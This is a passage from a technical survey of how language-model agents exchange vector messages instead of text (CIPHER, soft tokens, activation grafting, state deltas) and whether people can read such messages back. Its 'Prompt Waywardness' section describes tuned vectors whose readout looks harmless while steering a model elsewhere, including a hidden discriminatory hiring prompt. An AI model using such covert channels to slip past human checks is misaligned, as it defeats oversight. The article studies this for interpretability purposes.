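# Turning vector messages between language-model agents into text

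## What a vector message is and what it would mean to read one

A multi-agent system divides a task among several running language models, called agents, each with its own instructions. One agent may draft a plan, another criticise it and a third write the answer. In most such systems the agents send each other ordinary text. People can read that text afterwards to find out which agent proposed what and where an error began.

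Since about 2023, researchers have proposed systems in which one agent sends another the numbers from inside its own computation. These continuous values, called a vector message, go straight into the receiving model's computation without first being turned into text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys this work up to July 2026 and compares eighteen representative papers.

A vector message looks like a long list of numbers. Several methods can turn these numbers into words, and a readout is any text produced this way. The information a readout can show depends on what the vectors contain, which depends on where in the model they come from.

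### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, is a convenient example because its developer, Qwen, publishes its exact dimensions.

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 151,936 entries. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers looked up in a table. The embeddings then pass through 36 layers. At every position in the text, each layer uses attention to bring in information from earlier positions, then transforms the result with a small network. The vector that a layer outputs at one position is called a hidden state. It has the same length as an embedding, but it depends on all the text up to that position.

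After the last layer the model rescales the final hidden state (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that yields one score per vocabulary token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) writes the whole pass in two steps:

$$h_t = F(E(x_1), \ldots, E(x_t)), \qquad p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

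Here E looks up the embedding of a token x, F is the stack of layers, h is the final hidden state and W is the unembedding. The software then picks one token, often by a random draw from these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts the next pass.

For attention, every layer also computes three shorter sets of numbers at each position, called the query, the key and the value. The layer compares the current query with the keys of all positions up to that point and mixes their values in proportion to the match. Old keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache, or KV cache, and the model does not have to process the whole text again for every new token.

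Generation therefore has two phases that run at very different speeds. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In decoding, it produces one token per pass, and each pass can start only after the previous one finishes.

### Where a message leaves the sender and enters the receiver

Vector messages are possible because the layers of a transformer operate on vectors, not token numbers. Any vector of the right width can take the place of an embedding, even if it isn't in the embedding table. Similarly, *Agent Primitives* (2026) points out that a model's next output depends on the keys and values stored in its cache, not on the tokens that produced them.

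Liu classifies the proposals by what the sender transmits, which parts of sender and receiver correspond, and how the receiver takes the vectors in. For the "what", there are three main options:

- Embeddings. In CIPHER the sender does not pick a token but averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The average enters at the receiver's input.
- Hidden states. Interlat takes them from the sender's last layer and places them at the receiver's input, among the embeddings of its prompt. Other methods take a middle layer and add its hidden state to the receiver's own at the same layer.
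- KV caches. In LatentMAS the receiver puts the sender's keys and values in front of its own, layer by layer, and attends to them as if they were the start of its own text. Nine of Liu's eighteen papers transmit caches.

The correspondence is simple when both agents run the same model, and most methods assume that they do. Two different models may use vectors in incompatible ways even if the vectors have the same length, so a system that mixes models normally needs a trained translation step. Liu also distinguishes sending a message from reusing a cache. If two agents need the same long document, passing its cache from one to the other saves computation, but one agent hasn't told the other anything.

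Whether a vector message has paired text matters more for reading it than the type of vector does. A sender can write a message in the normal way and transmit the hidden states or cache entries from those positions. An observer can then compare the vectors with the text. Alternatively, the sender can take latent steps, in which it feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input without choosing a token. These steps produce no text to compare with the vectors.

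### The argument from bits per token

The usual argument for having agents send vectors instead of text is that a vector can carry more bits. A token chosen from a vocabulary of V tokens carries at most log₂ V bits, or 17.2 bits for Qwen3-8B. Liu estimates 15 to 17 bits for a token and about 40,000 bits for a single hidden state.

The larger number comes from multiplying the count of numbers in a hidden state by the bits used to store each one. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each, which gives 40,960 bits, and describes a bandwidth gap of about 2,700 times. Liu's premises, 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each, would give 131,072 bits. The essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* quotes a version of this comparison from the forecast *AI 2027*, in which a token holds roughly as much information as one floating-point number,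 while the model's internal vectors contain thousands of such numbers.

Sampling a token does discard information. Suppose an agent is choosing a meeting day, and its final hidden state gives "Thursday" a probability of 55% and "Friday" 40%. Once one of these words is sampled, a reader of the text can't tell how likely the other was. The sender keeps some of that information because its later positions can still attend to the cached keys and values, but a second agent that receives only the text has no access to them. The sender could use more tokens to write that Friday was nearly as good, and Liu acknowledges that a message of many tokens can carry far more than 17 bits.

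The figure of 40,000 bits, however, is a storage size. The information in a message depends on how many different messages the sender could have produced and the receiver could tell apart. For example, a token embedding in Qwen3-8B occupies 65,536 bits of memory, but because only 151,936 such embeddings exist, it carries at most 17.2 bits of information.

A hidden state is also a fixed function of the input, so after a 100-token prompt it can hold at most 1,721 bits about that prompt, however wide it is. The layers contribute computation, such as a sum already worked out, which can be very useful to a receiver but is a different benefit from extra bandwidth.

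*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a more careful formula. If n tokens can carry n log₂ V bits, then m vectors can carry

$$m \cdot d_{\mathrm{eff}} \cdot \log_2 B$$

bits, where d_eff is the number of coordinates that effectively vary and B the number of values per coordinate that remain distinguishable. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) likewise counts effective bits per dimension. With only two distinguishable values each, 18 coordinates would already exceed one Qwen3-8B token, so it is easy to believe that a vector can carry more than a token. How much more depends on quantities that the formula leaves open, and it assumes that every combination of values can occur.

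In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, the LatentMAS paper, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) assume that a hidden state is a mixture of 4,096 independent features, each absent, positive or negative. That allows 3 to the power of 4,096 states, or about 6,492 bits. Dividing by 17.2 gives their figure that latent steps "can be" 377 times as efficient as text for Qwen3-8B. The theorem counts the states this assumption permits and doesn't measure how many of them the model ever reaches.

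Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured a related quantity in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They froze a language model, put one vector in front of each text and tuned that vector by gradient descent until the model could reproduce the text from it. They measured information as the number of bits by which the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose input vectors also take up 65,536 bits, the best vectors supplied about 4,900 bits on passages from books, or about 7% of the storage. On random words, the number of recoverable tokens fell from 1,568 to 792, but the vectors still supplied about 4,500 bits. How much text a vector can hold thus depends on how uncertain the model is about the text, rather than on the text's length.

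These numbers are still large, and they support the case for vectors as much as they weaken it. Fluent prose is predictable, so its tokens also carry much less than the 17-bit maximum. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) fitted about 1,440 tokens of book text into one Llama-3.1-8B vector with exact reproduction, and the gain of 4,391 bits is roughly 3 bits per token. Text carries less than its maximum partly because readers need redundancy. In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), a natural-language record took about 20 tokens per stored item. A compact code took about 10.5, but the model decoded it less reliably.

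The cramming experiments do not establish that a sender produces such vectors. Kuratov and colleagues note that trained encoders, which must compress a text in one go, manage lossless ratios of only about ten tokens per vector. Ordinary hidden states are not even trained for lossless compression. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates how much information they contain in the small model Llama 3.2-1B, at positions from the first token to the 1,024th. The estimate rises with the number of preceding tokens, then levels off at a value that differs by layer. Because it depends on a trained autoencoder, the shape of the curve is more reliable than its height, but such a plateau does not fit the idea of a vector in which every stored bit is in use.

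### What a 200-token message costs

A system has to move all the stored bits, useful or not. The published Qwen3-8B configuration provides the values needed to calculate how many there are: a hidden width of 4,096, 36 layers, 8 key-value heads (groups of keys and values within a layer) of 128 numbers each, and 2 bytes per number.

| Form of the message | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | 200 × 4 bytes | 800 bytes |
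| Hidden states from one layer | 200 × 4,096 × 2 bytes | 1.64 MB |
| KV cache | 200 × 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes | 29.5 MB |

The first factor of 2 in the last row stands for key and value. The cache takes 147,456 bytes per token, nearly 37,000 times the size of the token's number. If the sender also passes on the cache of its own 2,000-token prompt, that adds 295 MB. Compression can reduce these sizes. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work on shrinking caches has shown them to be highly redundant, and Liu lists one method that makes them five to six times smaller. With that method, the cache for the message alone would still take about 5 MB, compared with 800 bytes for the text.

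The proposals therefore save computation rather than transmission, and how much they save depends on the type of message. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) points out that with text, the sender must generate the message and the receiver must encode it again. Generation is the slower step, because 200 tokens take 200 passes, one after another, while the receiver can take them all in with one parallel pass.

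A receiver that loads a KV cache doesn't have to process the inputs that produced it. Zou and colleagues prove that the receiver computes the same outputs as if it had processed those inputs again, because the same model produces the same keys and values from the same inputs. Vectors that enter at the receiver's input save less computation because they still have to go through every layer, as word embeddings do.

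A latent step takes the sender almost as long as writing a token, so the sender saves time only if it takes fewer steps than it would have written tokens. Zou and colleagues let each agent take at most 80 latent steps and report runs 4 to 4.3 times as fast as with text. When the message has paired text, the sender has already spent the full time needed to generate that text.

Liu puts the trade-off into one condition. A vector message pays off when

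$$t_{\mathrm{saved}} > t_{\mathrm{setup}} + \frac{S}{B} + t_{\mathrm{align}} + t_{\mathrm{inject}}$$

where S is the size of the message and B now stands for the bandwidth of the connection. The other terms are the time to set up the transfer, to adapt the vectors to the receiver and to insert them. For the 29.5 MB cache, S/B is about 24 milliseconds on a link of 10 gigabits per second and 2.4 seconds at 100 megabits per second. On a single accelerator chip the receiver may be able to use the cache where it lies. If the sender would otherwise have spent four seconds writing (200 tokens at 50 per second) and now needs only a few latent steps, even the slow link can come out ahead. If it wrote the text anyway, the transfer saves one parallel pass on the receiver's side, and the slow link loses badly.

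Liu's survey cites speed-ups of 2 to 24 times from several papers but warns against comparing them, because the papers use different hardware and define latency differently. It concludes that the evidence does not support a general claim that vector channels beat text.

### Three standards for a readout

The vectors may carry less than the words the sender would have written, or more, or something else. Recovering those words is therefore only one sense of reading the vectors, and a readout can succeed in one sense and fail in another. In the meeting example, the agent looking for a day has found that Ana is away on Tuesday, and it sends its vectors to a second agent, which writes the invitation.

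*Word recovery*, the narrowest standard, requires the readout to match what the sender would have written, for example "Ana is away on Tuesday, so Thursday is best". With paired text, a program can count the matching tokens. After latent steps, an evaluator has to restart the sender from the same point and use what it writes as a substitute. Sampling produces different wording each time, so a poor match does not prove that the content is missing.

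*Fact recovery* tests only whether the readout gives the message's content. A bare list such as "Tuesday, away, Ana, Thursday" would score well on it but badly on word recovery. The tool that writes the readout may guess a likely day without using the vectors, especially if it is a language model that has seen the question. Evaluators can check for this by substituting an other-example message, which the same sender produced for a different problem. If the readout still contains "Thursday" when the vectors concern a tax return, the word did not come from the vectors.

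A readout meets the standard of *equal effect* if the second agent behaves the same way, mistakes included, when it receives the readout instead of the vectors. Equal accuracy is weak evidence of this, because the second agent might have answered correctly without any message. A proper test therefore also needs runs with no message and runs with a message from a different example.

Even a perfect transcript of a vector can miss its effect on a model, as Tarasov and colleagues found. From their tuned vectors, a model reproduces the original passage without error. Yet when they placed such a vector before multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, HellaSwag and ARC, accuracy dropped, even with the original passage still in the context. When the model had to write out its answers, performance collapsed almost entirely. Blocking attention to the vector in the early layers restored performance.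 The vector evidently affected the model in a way that the passage does not. These vectors came from an artificial search rather than a sending agent, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how common it is in real messages.

The opposite failure can occur even with ordinary vectors. The single word "Thursday" would lead the second agent to write the same invitation, but a person would not learn from it why the first agent had ruled out Tuesday.

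## Averaged embeddings and nearest-token projection

An averaged embedding is the type of vector message closest to text, because it is a mixture of real token embeddings. A simple lookup should therefore be more likely to turn it back into words than any other type.

Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method, CIPHER, in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*. They claimed people could still read the messages by nearest-token projection, which replaces each vector with the vocabulary token whose embedding is closest to it.

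### How CIPHER makes and delivers a message

Pham and colleagues designed CIPHER for debates, in which several agents answer the same question, receive each other's answers and revise their own. In their motivating example, Meta's LLaMA2-70B writes "9" in an arithmetic problem where the right digit is "6". The model also gave "6" some probability, but the other agent receives only the "9".

At step t the CIPHER sender turns its scores z into probabilities p, using a temperature T, and averages the embeddings e of all V tokens:

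$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(z_t / T), \qquad \bar{e}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{V} p_{t,i}\, e_i$$

The sender appends this average to its own input and computes the next average. Every step is therefore a latent step, and the message has no paired text. Generation stops when the token embedding nearest to the newest average is the end-of-text token's, or when the message reaches a maximum length. The message is the whole series of averages.

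The temperature controls how mixed each average is. For the agent that gives "Thursday" 55% and "Friday" 40%, a temperature of 0.2 changes the shares to about 83% and 17%, ignoring other words. A temperature of 0.1 changes them to about 96% and 4%, so the average is nearly the embedding of "Thursday". Temperatures above 1 even out the probabilities and give more weight to unlikely words.

A debate runs in three stages:

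1. Each agent receives the embeddings of the question and instructions and generates a first message.
2. The system joins all the messages to the prompt embeddings, and each agent generates a revised message from this longer input. This stage can repeat.
3. After the last round, nearest-token projection turns the messages into text, and the system takes the answer of the agent with the lowest temperature.

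Two different models can exchange averaged embeddings if they share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into numbered tokens. LLaMA-65B and LLaMA2-70B, for example, share a tokenizer but have different embedding tables. When one sends to the other, CIPHER uses the sender's probabilities to take a weighted average of the receiver's embeddings, so the result lies in the receiver's embedding space. This doesn't work for models with different tokenizers, because a word that is one token for the sender may be several for the receiver.

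### What the debates showed

Pham and colleagues compared CIPHER with the same kind of debate in ordinary text, using two agents and three rounds. For both methods they searched for the best temperatures. For the larger datasets, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and arithmetic, they tuned on 200 questions and tested on another 200. With two copies of LLaMA2-70B, Pham and colleagues report these accuracies:

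| Test | Text debate | CIPHER | CIPHER temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64.8% ± 2.4 | 66.0% | 0.22 and 0.60 |
| High-school mathematics | 39.4% ± 0.9 | 41.5% | 0.10 and 0.82 |
| Psychology | 74.2% ± 0.7 | 75.0% | 0.10 and 0.20 |
| Formal logic | 49.2% ± 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.10 and 0.20 |
| Arithmetic | 81.1% ± 0.8 | 85.0% | 0.15 and 1.75 |

CIPHER scored higher on all five tests, but by small margins. On 200 questions, the gain is two or three more correct answers on GSM8K and about eight on arithmetic. CIPHER involves no random draws, so repeated runs give identical scores, but testing on only 200 questions still leaves uncertainty. On high-school mathematics, a majority vote over five separate answers reached 41.3% without debate.

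Debates between two different models give a reason to doubt that the vectors themselves caused the improvement. When LLaMA-65B debated arithmetic problems with LLaMA2-70B, its accuracy rose from 35.0% in the first round to 62.5% in the third with CIPHER, and from 32.5% to 60.5% with text. CIPHER's 2.5-point lead in the first round existed before the agents had exchanged anything, and LLaMA-65B then gained 27.5 points with vectors and 28 with text. LLaMA2-70B did slightly better with vectors, gaining one point, whereas it lost one with text.

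CIPHER also saves no computation. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the agents exchange as many averaged embeddings as they would have exchanged tokens. Liu calls the gains modest compared with those of cache methods and ranks embeddings as the least informative of the three types of message. Later papers, such as *KVComm* (2025) and *Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory* (2025), mostly use CIPHER as a baseline. The state-delta experiments set one agent's temperature to half the model's default and the other's to the default, instead of tuning them.

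### The evidence that people can read the messages

Pham and colleagues support the claim that converted debates are readable by printing examples. They do not report a score, such as the share of positions where the nearest token is also the most probable one, or name the distance measure that defines "nearest". In one printed debate about filling a water tank, the final answer repeatedly contains the non-word "gallions". They do not explain whether the model misspelled the word or the projection picked a wrong word piece.

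They also say that people can interpret a debate's result only if at least one agent runs at a low temperature. That agent's averages are close to the embeddings of single tokens, so it is the easiest case for the method. In the best arithmetic setting, the other agent ran at a temperature of 1.75, where an average differs much more from any single token's embedding.

Pham and colleagues tested where averaging matters by switching it off at some positions (an ablation). Two LLaMA2-70B agents sent averages only where the model was uncertain about the next token, and took the most probable token everywhere else. Uncertainty was measured either by the entropy of the probabilities (how spread out they are) or by how far the highest one fell short of 100%. Accuracy on arithmetic stayed close to that of full CIPHER, but it dropped sharply when the rule was reversed and the agents sent averages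 only at confident positions.

"Let Models Speak Ciphers" concludes that CIPHER benefits from the information it keeps when the model is uncertain. Reading each vector as a single token conveys the least at those positions.

The sharp drop may have a second cause. The two agents were copies of one model and differed only in temperature. With the reversed rule, both take the top token where uncertainty is high, and elsewhere their averaged embeddings are close to those of single tokens. The agents therefore tend to write nearly the same answer and have little to debate. The ablation does not separate the effect of losing information from the effect of losing variety between the agents.

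### Why the nearest token can be the wrong one

At uncertain positions, projection can return a token that the sender had almost ruled out. Two dimensions are enough to show how. The example and the derivations from it, here and under the next heading, are the author's own and do not come from the cited papers. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens:

| Token | Embedding | Probability |
|---|---|---|
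| "6" | (4, 0) | 49.5% |
| "9" | (0, 4) | 49.5% |
| "8" | (2, 1) | 1% |

The average embedding is (2.00, 1.99). Its distance is 2.82 from "6", 2.84 from "9" and 0.99 from "8", so nearest-token projection returns "8", even though the sender assigned that digit a probability of 1%.

The chosen token depends on the measure of closeness. Some projection methods pick the token with the highest dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. That gives 8.00 for "6", 7.96 for "9" and 5.99 for "8", so the readout would be "6". But the dot product favours long embeddings. If the vocabulary also contained "7" at (5, 5), that token would be chosen, with a dot product of 19.95, even if its probability were near zero.

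For an even mixture of two tokens with embeddings a and b, a third token c lies nearer to the average than either of them exactly when

$$(a - c) \cdot (b - c) < 0$$

Geometrically, c then lies inside the sphere whose diameter runs from a to b. If all embeddings were equally long and at right angles to each other, this could never happen, because the expression would equal the squared length of c, which is never negative. It requires a token that shares features with both candidates, as one digit or weekday might with two others. The printed CIPHER debates cannot show how often this happens in real vocabularies, which would have to be measured.

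There is also a guarantee for confident positions. Let the top token have probability p, let δ be the distance from its embedding to the nearest other embedding, and let D be the distance to the farthest one. The average then lies at most (1 − p)D from the top token, and projection must return that token whenever

$$p > 1 - \frac{\delta}{2D}$$

For example, 75% is enough if the nearest neighbour is half as far away as the farthest token. Below the threshold, the result may still be right, but it isn't guaranteed.

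High temperatures push messages below the threshold. As the token probabilities even out, every average moves towards the mean of the whole embedding table and the same few tokens near it, whatever the question was. This would explain why Pham and colleagues need a low-temperature agent to get readable results.

### Recovering the mixture instead of one token

A more informative readout would list several tokens with their weights, such as "6" and "9" at about half each. Recovering these tokens and weights from the average alone is possible only under certain assumptions about the probabilities.

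With only the three tokens "6", "9" and "8", the weights follow exactly. The two coordinates give two equations, and a third comes from the fact that the weights add up to 1. Adding "7" at (5, 5) makes four unknowns, and different distributions now produce the same vector:

| Token | Distribution A | Distribution B |
|---|---|---|
| "6" | 49.5% | 7% |
| "9" | 49.5% | 22% |
| "8" | 1% | 61% |
| "7" | 0% | 10% |

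Both average to (2.00, 1.99), so a sender that splits its probability between "6" and "9" would transmit the same vector as a sender that gives "8" the highest probability. Neither the receiver nor a human observer can tell from this vector which sender produced it.

LLaMA2-70B has 32,000 tokens and embeddings of 8,192 numbers. An averaged embedding therefore gives 8,192 equations for 32,000 unknown token weights, and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 adds one more. The weights can still shift in at least 23,807 independent directions without changing the average. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a small enough shift in any of these directions leaves a valid distribution. An arbitrary distribution therefore cannot be recovered from its average.

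A real sender's distribution is not arbitrary, however, because it comes from a single final hidden state, which also has only 8,192 numbers. Some models, such as GPT-2, use one table as both embedding and unembedding. For them the average even determines the distribution, provided that the embeddings do not all lie in one hyperplane. The average is then the gradient of a strictly convex function of the scaled hidden state,

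$$\bar{e} = \nabla_\theta \log \sum_{i=1}^{V} \exp(e_i \cdot \theta), \qquad \theta = h / T$$

and a strictly convex function never has the same gradient at two points. An observer who knows the table could in principle solve for θ and compute every probability, although rounding to 16 bits would blur the result. A model with two separate tables offers no such guarantee, and counting equations does not settle the matter for it either way.

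Another option is sparse decomposition, which looks for a handful of tokens whose weighted average comes closest to the vector. In the four-token example, the best pair is "6" and "9" at nearly equal weights, which misses the average by 0.007. The next-best pair, "9" and "8", misses it by 0.55. Because the method assumes that only a few tokens have substantial weight, it finds the right answer if distribution A produced the message and a badly wrong one if distribution B did.

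If that assumption holds exactly, two different mixtures of at most k tokens can't have the same average as long as no embedding among any 2k of them is a weighted combination of the others with weights that add up to 1. This condition can hold for larger k when there are more dimensions, up to k = 4,096 in 8,192 dimensions. In practice, the limit is probably tokens with nearly identical embeddings, which can't be distinguished once the vector is slightly rounded.

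Some systems limit how many tokens go into each mixture. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) describes models that sample k tokens at each step and feed back a mixture of only those. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cuts each distribution to at most 30 tokens before averaging. CIPHER averages over the whole vocabulary, so a short list of tokens can only approximate its messages, and the approximation gets worse as the temperature rises.

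Whoever runs the sender can more easily save the top token probabilities before averaging the embeddings. In *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (2025), the model samples a token at every step and feeds back a blend of that token and the distribution it came from, so each blended input is paired with a sampled token that can serve as its text.

### How far the top token dominates

A list of weights would still describe a message poorly if the receiving model responds only to the largest weight. The best measurements of whether this happens come from soft-token reasoning, in which a single model feeds averaged embeddings, calculated the same way as CIPHER's, back to itself while working on a problem. *Soft Thinking* (2025) presents this method as a way to explore several lines of reasoning in parallel, reports higher accuracy with shorter outputs, and, based on qualitative examples,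 describes the reasoning as still interpretable.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea of parallel exploration on nearly a million reasoning steps of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. At each step they compared the model's predictions after three inputs: the full average, its most probable token alone, and its second most probable token alone. The predictions after the average almost matched those after the top token, but often differed from those after the second token by nearly the maximum possible amount.

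The researchers also built balanced inputs by hand, with 60% of the weight on one token and 40% on another with a different meaning. Intermediate predictions, read with the logit lens, reflected both tokens for the first two or three layers. After that, the 60% token dominated.

Wu and colleagues tested three models on eight benchmarks, and plain soft thinking had a lower average score than ordinary sampling for all three. QwQ-32B, for example, averaged 80.1% with soft thinking and 82.4% with ordinary sampling. These results conflict with the gains that *Soft Thinking* reports. Adding random noise to the weights raised the QwQ-32B average to 83.0%.

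The top token dominates partly because most averages are hardly mixed to begin with. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) measured the average entropy of the mixing weights at 0.18 nats for QwQ-32B and 0.10 for the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. For two tokens, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 nats, a 96%/4% split about 0.18, and a 98%/2% split about 0.10. Replacing one average with its top token produced hidden states whose cosine similarity to the originals was 0.996 for QwQ-32B and 0.998 for Qwen2-1.5B, where 1 means the same direction. At high-entropy positions, the weight was mostly split between prepositions or punctuation marks rather than competing answers.

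For such messages, the sequence of top tokens nearly meets the standard of equal effect, at least when each position is considered separately, but small differences can add up over a long text. Wu and colleagues found that soft reasoning follows the model's most probable text closely at first and gradually departs from it.

These averages are too lopsided to show how a model handles a real mixture. *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) tested more balanced ones. It blended three words with obvious colours, such as blood, grass and sky, giving one word half the weight and the others a quarter each, and asked the model for the colour. The colour of the word with the most weight received 99.5% on average, compared with the 50% it would receive if the model followed the weights.

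Backour also scored how well a mixture of two tokens survives the model's layers. A score of 1 means the mixing proportions are preserved, and 0 means the model treats the token with the larger share as if it were the only one. The score fell from 0.63 for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to 0.13 for the one with 27 billion. The same architectures with random parameters scored 0.82 and 0.61, so training causes most of the loss.

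Feeding averages back adds another loss, even if the layers preserve every mixture perfectly. Let w be the weight on token A, with the rest on token B, and let u = 2w − 1, so that u is 0 for an even mixture and 1 for pure A. Backour derives the rule

$$u_{t+1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{b_t + L_t\, u_t}{2}\right)$$

where L measures how differently the model would continue after A and after B, and b is a preference that both continuations share. With b = 0, a value of L above 2 amplifies any majority. At L = 4, a mixture of 55% and 45% becomes 97% and 3% within five steps. Below 2 the opposite happens: mixtures of 70/30 and 30/70 both drift towards an even split until no one can tell which was which. In runs of Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, L stayed mostly above 2.

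CIPHER's sender also feeds back its averages, so the same rule should apply to it. But Backour shows that applying a temperature to the fed-back scores divides L by that temperature. The temperature of 1.75 from the arithmetic debates would reduce an L of 4 to about 2.3, close to the point where majorities stop growing. High-temperature CIPHER messages may therefore stay more mixed than the soft tokens in these experiments.

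CIPHER's ablation is hard to reconcile with the later findings. If models respond almost only to the top token, averages at uncertain positions should not help much. The tests used different models and temperatures, and the ablation may partly reflect variety between the agents. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found signs of a model tracking several candidates at once only in small models trained with latent steps from the start, so models that learn to work with mixtures could also behave differently. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) got its best results by training with soft tokens and then using ordinary ones, so training with mixtures can help even when using them afterward does not seem to.

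### Trained vectors that project to unrelated text

CIPHER's averages always lie in the convex hull of the token embeddings, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Pham and colleagues chose averages for this reason, since a model might not be able to use vectors from outside the hull. A model may still handle vectors inside the hull badly. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) describes reasoning that degrades or repeats itself when a model meets unfamiliar soft tokens.

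Trained vectors have no such restriction, and a fluent readout of them can be entirely misleading. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) studied continuous prompts, which are short series of vectors that researchers tune by gradient descent and place beside a frozen model's input to make it perform a task. They noted that these prompts usually project to seemingly irrelevant tokens, and then asked whether they could choose the text a prompt projects to.

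Their procedure tuned a prompt for both high accuracy on the task and a small distance to the embeddings of a chosen target text. They used GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, five classification tasks and 62 target texts unrelated to those tasks, some of them instructions for other tasks and some random sentences. On four of the five tasks, the projections overlapped with the target by at least 94% on average, with a relative drop in accuracy of 2% or less. On TREC, a question classification task, the overlap was 86% and the drop was 2.3%.

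One prompt projected exactly to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, yet a model using it sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy. Another prompt, used for rating film reviews, projected to a line of program code. Prompts that projected to a correct description of their task did no better than prompts that projected to irrelevant text.

This works because projection maps a region of infinitely many vectors to each token. Tuning can move a vector within that region without changing the readout, and the layers above can turn small movements into very different behaviour. Accuracy fell less in larger versions of GPT-2, by 0.2% in the largest and 1.2% in the smallest. Very short prompts were more limited, and four-token prompts stayed accurate only when the overlap was below 60%.

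Khashabi and colleagues searched for these prompts deliberately, so their result shows that misleading vectors exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them. An untrained CIPHER sender runs no such search, but any system that tunes its vectors for the receiver's success could find misleading ones, as could anyone who wants to hide an instruction. Khashabi and colleagues describe a supplier whose prompt for ranking job applicants discriminates against a minority but projects to a harmless description of the task, so a customer who checked only the readout would approve it.

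## How hidden states are sent from one agent to another

Unlike an averaged embedding, a hidden state usually does not lie among the token embeddings that the receiver was trained to take as input. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that final-layer states in Qwen3-4B are on average about 140 times as long as token embeddings. A system that sends hidden states must either insert them between the receiver's layers, where the receiver's own vectors are similar, or adapt them to the receiver's input.

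The designs also differ in how much paired text they leave for checking a readout.

### Inserting states between the receiver's layers

The simplest design sends a single vector. Vignav Ramesh and Kenneth Li use it in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, where they call hidden states "activations". Other researchers call their method "activation grafting". The sender processes its prompt up to layer k, and the receiver processes its own prompt up to layer j. The system then replaces the hidden state at the receiver's last token with the one from the sender's last token, and the receiver continues from the next layer.

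Ramesh and Li also tried adding or averaging the two vectors, but overwriting worked best. They suggest this is because a sum is about twice as long as a normal hidden state, and because the receiver loses little when its vector is overwritten, since its earlier positions still hold its own prompt. They tried every pair of layers from 1 to 30 and chose layer 26 for both agents. If the agents run different models, a linear map fitted once on general text can convert the vectors, and nothing else needs training.

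In one test, the sender's prompt says that a person is at a landmark, and the receiver must name the country. When both agents were copies of the same model, grafting did nearly as well as a single agent that saw both prompts. Ramesh and Li argue that one graft passes on everything the sender knows about its prompt, but this test can't establish that because its answers are so short.

The sender writes no text, so the vector has no text paired with it. But the vector comes at the end of a known prompt, so an observer can let the sender continue from there to see what it would have written.

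State deltas accompany a complete written message. In *Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory*, Tang, Su and colleagues use one model for all agents. While the sender writes, the system records how the hidden state at a chosen layer changes from each token to the next. The receiver gets the text in its prompt, and at each token of the message the system adds the matching change to the receiver's own hidden state:

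$$s_i = h^{A}_{i} - h^{A}_{i-1}, \qquad h^{B}_{i} \leftarrow h^{B}_{i} + s_i$$

Here A is the sender, B is the receiver and i is the token's position in the message. Tang and colleagues send changes in the hidden states, called deltas, because the full states also reflect the sender's instructions, which could interfere with the receiver's. On formal logic questions, two debating copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.6% with text alone, 46.2% with text plus full states and 52.0% with text plus deltas.

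The method requires no training, only a preliminary search for the best one to three layers. Adding deltas at every layer sharply reduced accuracy. When agents held different documents and had to exchange facts, deltas raised the scores of the two Qwen models by at most 1.4 points over text. Gains were larger in debates, up to 8 points for Qwen2.5-7B in college mathematics. Some of these numbers are uncertain, since the paper gives 24.2% for Llama-3.1-8B in college mathematics in its main results and 29.7% in a later comparison.

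Each delta comes with a written token and gives the change in the sender's hidden state since the previous token, not the full state. Adding up the first i deltas gives the sender's state at token i minus its state at the end of the prompt. The message does not include that starting state, so an observer using a readout method that needs complete hidden states has to get the starting state from whoever runs the sender.

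### Training a receiver to accept last-layer states

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a system that replaces the text of a plan with the hidden states that produced it. An instruction-tuned model writes a plan for a task, and Interlat saves the last-layer hidden state from which the model chose each token. If the plan begins "Ana is away on Tuesday", the first vector is the state from which the model chose "Ana".

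The receiver, called the actor, gets the task as ordinary text, followed by the vectors between a start marker and an end marker. The vectors first pass through an adapter, a small network that uses attention and a projection to rescale and reinterpret them. Du and colleagues train both the adapter and the actor.

The actor could learn to ignore the vectors, since it already has the task description. The training loss therefore has three parts:

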